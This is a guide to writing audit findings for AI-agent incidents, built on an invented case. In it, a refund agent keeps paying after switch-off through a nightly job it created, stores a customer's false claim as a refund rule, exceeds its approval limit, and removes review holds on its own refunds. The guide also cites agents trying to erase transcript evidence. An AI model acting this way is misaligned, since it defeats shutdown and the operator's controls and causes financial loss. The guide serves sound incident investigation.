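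*Investigation* summarises a format in which the causes should include deeper, systemic ones as well as the immediate one, and the analysis may use only information from the factual part. A reader who rejects the analysis can therefore still use the facts. An auditor can get the same benefit by numbering the lines of the incident log and citing them in each finding. If no line supports a claim, the auditor should add the evidence or delete the claim.

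Recommendations go in a separate list, because one repair often deals with several findings.

### An invented incident

Everything in this example is invented. On Monday 11 May 2026, the online shop launched its refund agent. The agent had stored memory and could change customer records. Its system prompt required a manager's approval for any refund above £50. By 8 June it had made 412 refunds worth £15,120.

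| Line | Date and time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 May, 11:32 | A customer claims in a chat that damaged orders need no approval for a refund | Conversation log |
| 2 | 19 May, 11:33 | The agent stores this as a general rule, in memory entry 118 | Memory change log |
| 3 | 21 May, 15:05 | The agent creates a job that starts it at 02:00 every night to handle requests from the shop's web form | Scheduler log |
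| 4 | 4 June, 16:10 | The operations manager switches the agent off after a query about a £240 refund | Administrator log |
| 5 | 5 June, from 02:00 | 9 refunds, £612 | Payment provider |
| 6 | 6 June, from 02:00 | 7 refunds, £498 | Payment provider |
| 7 | 7 June, from 02:00 | 5 refunds, £407 | Payment provider |
| 8 | 8 June, from 02:00 | 3 refunds, £283 | Payment provider |
| 9 | 8 June, 09:20 | The bookkeeper notices the new refunds | Email to the manager |
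| 10 | 8 June, 09:41 | Staff revoke the agent's payment key | Payment provider |
| 11 | 8 June, 10:15 | Staff save a copy of the nightly job and disable it | Scheduler log |

The software saved the agent's reasoning text during chats but not during the night runs. Staff reviewed 41 refunds to decide whether the shop had owed the money. These were the 24 made after the switch-off and 17 earlier ones above £50 that had no approval. The auditor finished the report on 19 June.

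### The four findings

> **Finding 1. Runtime presence: the agent kept issuing refunds after staff switched it off**\
> **Criteria:** Under the shop's shutdown procedure of 1 May, the agent must make no payments after a manager switches it off.\
> **Condition:** The agent issued 24 refunds worth £1,800 on the four nights after the switch-off (lines 4 to 8).\
> **Cause:** The off switch stopped only the chat service, not the nightly job, which had its own access to the model and the payment key. The shop did not require approval for new jobs, and nobody kept a list of them.\
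> **Effect:** The shop did not owe nine of the refunds, worth £790. The payment key had no spending limit and the account held about £61,000, so the loss could have been much larger.\
> **Confidence:** Confidence is high. The payment provider's records, which the agent could not change, match the scheduler log on all four nights. Neither shows any activity by the agent on the 11 nights since staff disabled the job. The shop's other scheduled jobs run at least weekly, so each has had time to run since then. The auditor found no other copies of the agent in the scheduler, the cloud account or the list of keys, but did not search staff laptops.

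> **Finding 2. Memory authority: a customer's claim became a refund rule.** **Criteria:** Under the refund policy of 1 May, only the operations manager may change refund rules. **Condition:** The agent stored a customer's claim as a general rule (lines 1 and 2). On 8 June, 3 of its 340 memory entries contained the rule: entry 118 and two summaries the agent had based on it. **Cause:** The memory software recorded the source of each entry but did not limit what a customer's statement could authorise. **Effect:** At least one of the three entries was in the model's input for all 29 unapproved refunds above £50 that followed. The shop did not owe 12 of these refunds, worth £1,670. Finding 4 includes the same loss. **Confidence:** The auditor has high confidence that the rule contributed to the unapproved refunds. The auditor repeated 12 of the requests five times each, using a dummy payment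 service. The agent paid without approval in 54 of 60 runs with the three entries in memory, and in 3 of 60 without them. When the auditor removed three unrelated entries instead, it paid without approval in 55 of 60. The auditor read all 340 entries and found no other refund rule from a customer. The auditor did not ask the customer why they made the claim.

> **Finding 3. The agent changed customer records without permission.** **Criteria:** The agent may add refund notes, and may change contact details when the customer asks. Only staff may remove a "check first" mark, which holds a customer's refunds for review. **Condition:** The agent made 1,264 changes to customer records, of which 1,243 were authorised, 6 were unauthorised and 15 remain unknown. The six unauthorised changes removed "check first" marks. The shop wrote to 24 customers whose delivery addresses the agent had replaced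 with no request on file. Nine confirmed their requests. The other 15 had not replied by 19 June, so their changes are the unknown ones. **Cause:** The order system let the agent edit every field in a customer's record, including the mark meant to hold its own refunds. **Effect:** All six customers then received refunds that the shop did not owe. Finding 4 includes these refunds. The shop has sent no parcels to the 15 new addresses. **Confidence:** The auditor has high confidence in the number of changes, which comes from a change history that the agent could not edit. In four of the six removals, the agent gave the held refund as the reason in its reasoning text. The other two happened at night, so the agent's reason is unknown. The auditor has not checked the emails the agent sent, because the email provider had not supplied its log by 19 June.

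> **Finding 4. Operating rules: the agent exceeded its refund limit**\
> **Criteria:** The system prompt in force throughout the period required a manager's approval for any refund above £50.\
> **Condition:** The agent made 38 refunds above £50. Of these, 31, totalling £3,720, had no approval.\
> **Cause:** The limit existed only as an instruction. The payment service accepted any amount from the agent's key and did not check for approval. The false rule in memory contributed to 29 of the 31 refunds. The other two came before it. For one, worth £52, the agent's reasoning text shows that it subtracted a £4 delivery charge before applying the limit. For the other, worth £128, the reasoning text does not mention the limit.\
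> **Effect:** Staff would have approved 19 of the 31 refunds and refused 12, worth £1,670. Seven of those 12, worth £720, also appear in finding 1, so the total loss in findings 1 and 4 is £1,740.\
> **Confidence:** Confidence is high for the count, which comes from the payment provider's records and the shop's approval log. It is medium for the loss, because the staff who reviewed the refunds already knew about the incident. The auditor did not check whether the shop owed the 364 refunds of £50 or less that the agent made before the switch-off.

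The loss in finding 4 is less than half the value of the unapproved refunds because many of those customers had received broken goods. Adding up the losses in all four findings would overstate the total, since the same refund can result from a false memory entry, a missing limit and a job that nobody stopped.

### A poor draft and its correction

This is how finding 1 might read if a tired manager wrote it on the morning of 8 June:

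> After its shutdown, the rogue agent secretly kept itself alive and stole thousands of pounds. It ignored the off switch. There are no other copies. Monitoring should be improved.

| Poor draft | Correction | Problem with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| "secretly kept itself alive" | A nightly job, which the agent had created 14 days before the switch-off, kept starting it | Claims a motive without evidence |
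| "stole thousands of pounds" | The agent issued 24 refunds worth £1,800, of which the shop did not owe £790 | Exaggerates the amount and alleges a crime |
| "ignored the off switch" | The off switch stopped the chat service but not the nightly job | Blames the agent for a control that did not work |
| "There are no other copies" | The auditor searched the scheduler, the cloud account and the list of keys and found none, but did not search staff laptops | Treats an incomplete search as proof |
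| "Monitoring should be improved" | The lead developer will make the off switch revoke the payment key and disable all the agent's jobs by 3 July | Gives no owner, date or test |

"Rogue" has no correction because the finding doesn't need the word. GAO's *Report Content*, the Yellow Book's guidance on report writing, advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism. It also notes that only a court may be able to decide whether an act was fraud, which is a good reason to avoid "stole".

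### Choosing the words

GAO asks auditors to relate the cases they found to the total number of cases or the number they examined. The 31 unapproved refunds in finding 4 are 82 per cent of the 38 that needed approval, but only 8 per cent of all 412. The 82 per cent figure is the right one for judging the limit, because the other 374 refunds could not have broken it. As with AISI's tests, the finding should state the unit being counted.

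An auditor should write "not found" only after looking. *Standard format of final report*, which reproduces the international format for accident reports, requires a note wherever information was unavailable or irrelevant. An audit should also make clear whether a search was impossible or the auditor chose not to make it. In the example, staff laptops and the email log are both gaps, but the auditor would have needed help only with the email log.

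Even a thorough search can miss an agent's action if the action would have erased its own evidence. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to trigger resets that would have erased recent transcript entries, and found no evidence that the agents had succeeded by 13 July. They added that they would not necessarily have seen a successful attempt, but thought success unlikely because the agents had tried hard and kept failing. This is a good model for a negative finding because the reader learns both the result and how much to rely on it.

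Each confidence rating should have its basis beside it, because readers can't judge a "high" rating without knowing which records agreed and whether the agent could have changed them. GAO generally considers evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party more reliable than evidence from the audited organisation's managers, and an auditor's own tests more reliable than indirect evidence. It also warns that a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, so one page from the payment provider may be stronger evidence than thousands of pages of transcripts that the agent could edit.

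GAO wants important limitations stated beside the findings they affect as well as in the methods section. The extra length is worthwhile because people copy findings into emails and briefings without the methods section. A serious enough gap can become its own finding. The shop might add, as a fifth finding, that its software saved no reasoning text at night.

The auditor needs to be most careful when writing about motive. On 21 May the agent's reasoning text mentioned a backlog of requests from the web form and didn't mention being switched off. The auditor can write that "the agent's reasoning text gives the backlog as the reason for creating the job". To write that the agent created the job because of the backlog, the auditor would need support from reruns with and without a backlog. Nothing in the example supports the claim that the agent was trying to avoid being switched off.

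Wijk and colleagues were similarly careful in describing the attack on Hugging Face, which they wrote "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. They had extensive reasoning text to support that sentence. They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and wrote, "We don't know why." Auditors should be willing to write that sentence, because people who summarize the report will soon repeat a plausible guess as fact.

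A finding that names the failed control should also say what the agent did. If finding 3 mentioned only the order system's broad permissions, the model's developer would not learn that the agent had removed marks that were holding up its refunds. If it mentioned only the agent, the shop might replace the model and give the new one the same permissions.

Finally, the report should state what the auditor left out. Under GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, auditors disclose that they omitted something and why, and consider whether the omission could distort the results or hide wrongdoing. METR's redaction statement at the front of the Hugging Face investigation does some of this. The shop's version could be: "This report leaves out customers' names and the payment key's identifier to protect privacy and security. The auditor did not remove any findings or change any figures."

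### Rating severity

GAO has auditors consider the size and likelihood of the effect a weakness could have. Its definitions concern the audited organisation's own objectives, which is too narrow for an agent that can harm people outside the organisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Ezell and colleagues quote both definitions and note that their framework of causes can also be used for hazards. Neither source proposes severity ratings, but an auditor can use the distinction to give each finding one rating for the harm that occurred and another for the harm that could occur.

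The shop could use the scale below for both ratings, taking the higher level if the two columns differ. The thresholds are invented. An organisation should choose its own before an incident, because a £10,000 loss could close a small shop but would barely affect a large one.

| Level | Financial loss | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under £1,000 | None |
| Medium | £1,000 to £10,000 | Reversible |
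| High | Over £10,000 | Lasting |

| Finding | Harm done | Harm possible | Reason for the rating of harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds after the switch-off | Low | High | The key could have emptied an account holding £61,000 |
| 2. False rule in memory | Medium | High | Any customer could add a rule that applied to everyone, with no limit on payments |
| 3. Changes to customer records | Medium (provisional) | Medium | The agent could change any record, but the shop keeps a history and can reverse the changes |
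| 4. Refunds above the limit | Medium | High | The payment service accepted any amount |

Estimates of possible harm can turn into speculation, so the auditor should base them on what the agent's access allowed, preferably after a test with dummy data. The auditor should also note how likely the harm was. In finding 1, a large loss was quite likely to go unnoticed because the refunds continued over a weekend and nobody checked the account until Monday.

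The two ratings should stay separate. Averaging them would make finding 1 "medium", which describes neither the £790 the shop lost nor the £61,000 it could have lost. The shop can use the harm-done rating to decide whom to compensate and the harm-possible rating to decide what to repair first.

In this case the first repair should be a limit in the payment service. The agent's refunds averaged about £520 a day, so a limit of £50 for each unapproved refund and £1,000 a day in total would leave room for normal business. It would also have limited the possible loss over the four nights to £4,000. That would lower the rating for harm possible from high to medium in finding 1, and probably in findings 2 and 4 if staff checked the account at least once a week.

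### Recommendations that someone can test

GAO asks for recommendations that address the cause of a finding, go to people with the authority to act, and are specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable. "Improve monitoring" fails because nobody could show whether it had been done. A simple remedy is to write each recommendation together with a test of whether it has been carried out.

| Recommendation | Findings | Owner | Date | Test that would prove it done |
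|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the payment service reject unapproved refunds above £50 and stop the agent's refunds at £1,000 a day | 1, 2, 4 | Operations manager | 26 June | Using the agent's key on a test account, request £50.01 without approval and then with it. The service refuses the first request and pays the second. Then request small refunds until the total reaches £1,000. The service refuses the next one |
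| Make the off switch revoke the payment key and disable every job that can start the agent | 1 | Lead developer | 3 July | Schedule a harmless nightly payment attempt on a test account, then use the switch. The payment provider's log shows no attempt over the next seven nights |
| Prevent customers' statements from changing refund rules | 2 | Lead developer | 10 July | A colleague writes 60 false claims that the developer has not seen, and follows each with a request above £50 to a dummy service that has no limit. The agent pays none without approval |
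| Remove the agent's permission to edit "check first" marks | 3 | Lead developer | 26 June | Try to remove a mark on a test record using the agent's account. The system refuses |
| Resolve the 15 unexplained address changes | 3 | Head of customer service | 26 June | Each record has either the customer's confirmation or the old address restored |

In a real report, each owner should be a named person, because a job title can pass from one person to another, and two people may each believe the other is responsible. Someone other than the owner should run the test and attach the result. The payment test includes a refund that should succeed, since a service that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden requests. The memory test uses a dummy service with no limit because the new payment limit would otherwise hide a failure.

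Even after sixty clean runs, the memory repair could still have a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, by the rule of three. The payment limit is the stronger control because it does not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. The shop should keep the agent off until it passes the first four tests, and reopen a finding if a later test fails.

### The order of the report

The auditor shouldn't save urgent findings for the final report. GAO encourages interim reports on matters that need immediate attention, and the shop needed to hear about the missing payment limit on the day the auditor discovered it. The final report can then follow this order:

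| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Summary | What happened, whether the agent has stopped, who is affected, what is still unknown, and the most urgent recommendation |
| 2. Scope and terms | The questions, dates and systems covered; related matters not covered; who chose and paid the auditor; what the report leaves out |
| 3. Methods | Records used and their coverage, how the auditor chose samples, reruns, any AI analysts, and any records that someone refused or supplied late |
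| 4. Facts | The numbered log and the main counts, with a source for each |
| 5. Analysis | The possible explanations, with evidence for and against each |
| 6. Findings and causes | The four elements, confidence and severity for each finding, then the deeper causes that several findings share |
| 7. Recommendations | Action, owner, date and test |
| 8. Responses | What the people responsible accept or dispute, and the auditor's reply |
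| 9. Appendices | Log extracts, file hashes, settings for the reruns, and the full list of changes |

The underlying cause might be that the shop launched the agent without making anyone responsible for what the agent could access or create. That would explain the unlisted job, the unlimited key and the editable marks better than three separate oversights would.

The responses can improve the report as well as make it fairer. Suppose the operations manager objects that the shutdown procedure never mentioned scheduled jobs. The auditor should include the objection in the report. It doesn't change the condition, but it shows that the procedure also needs fixing, and the auditor should add that to the recommendations.

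Before the report goes out, an experienced person who did not work on the audit should check every figure, name and date against the evidence. GAO calls this referencing. In a small company, the outside accountant could do it in an afternoon. The checker should also recalculate the totals, because a reader who finds one wrong sum will doubt the rest.

### Versions for different readers

Engineers need enough detail to repeat the tests and make the repairs. Affected people need to know what happened to them and what to do now, and they shouldn't have to read about the memory software to find out. The public needs the scale, the causes and the planned repairs, without private data or details that would help someone attack a system that still has the flaw. The unexplained address changes from finding 3 might appear like this:

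| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| Engineers | The agent's account changed the delivery address on 24 customer records with no linked request. Nine customers confirmed the change and 15 cases remain open. The appendix lists the record numbers, times and previous values. |
| An affected customer | Our AI agent changed your delivery address on 27 May, and we cannot find a request from you. We have sent nothing to the new address and will not do so until you confirm it. Please reply or call us. If we do not hear from you by 26 June, we will restore your old address. |
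| The public | The agent changed delivery addresses for 15 customers without any request that the shop could find. The shop does not yet know whether the customers asked for these changes, and has sent no parcels to the new addresses. |

Insurers may want a version too. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that the industry develop standard templates for reporting incidents and claims. The engineers' version is the closest to such a report, but the shop should ask its insurer what the report must contain early, while the records still exist.

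The auditor should write the full report first and base every other version on it. Shortening a report can introduce errors. An Australian briefing on the Medicare incident, for example, turned a limited reassurance into a much broader one. Whoever checked the figures in the full report should also compare each shorter version with it, paying most attention to qualifiers such as "at least", "not yet" and "that the shop could find".
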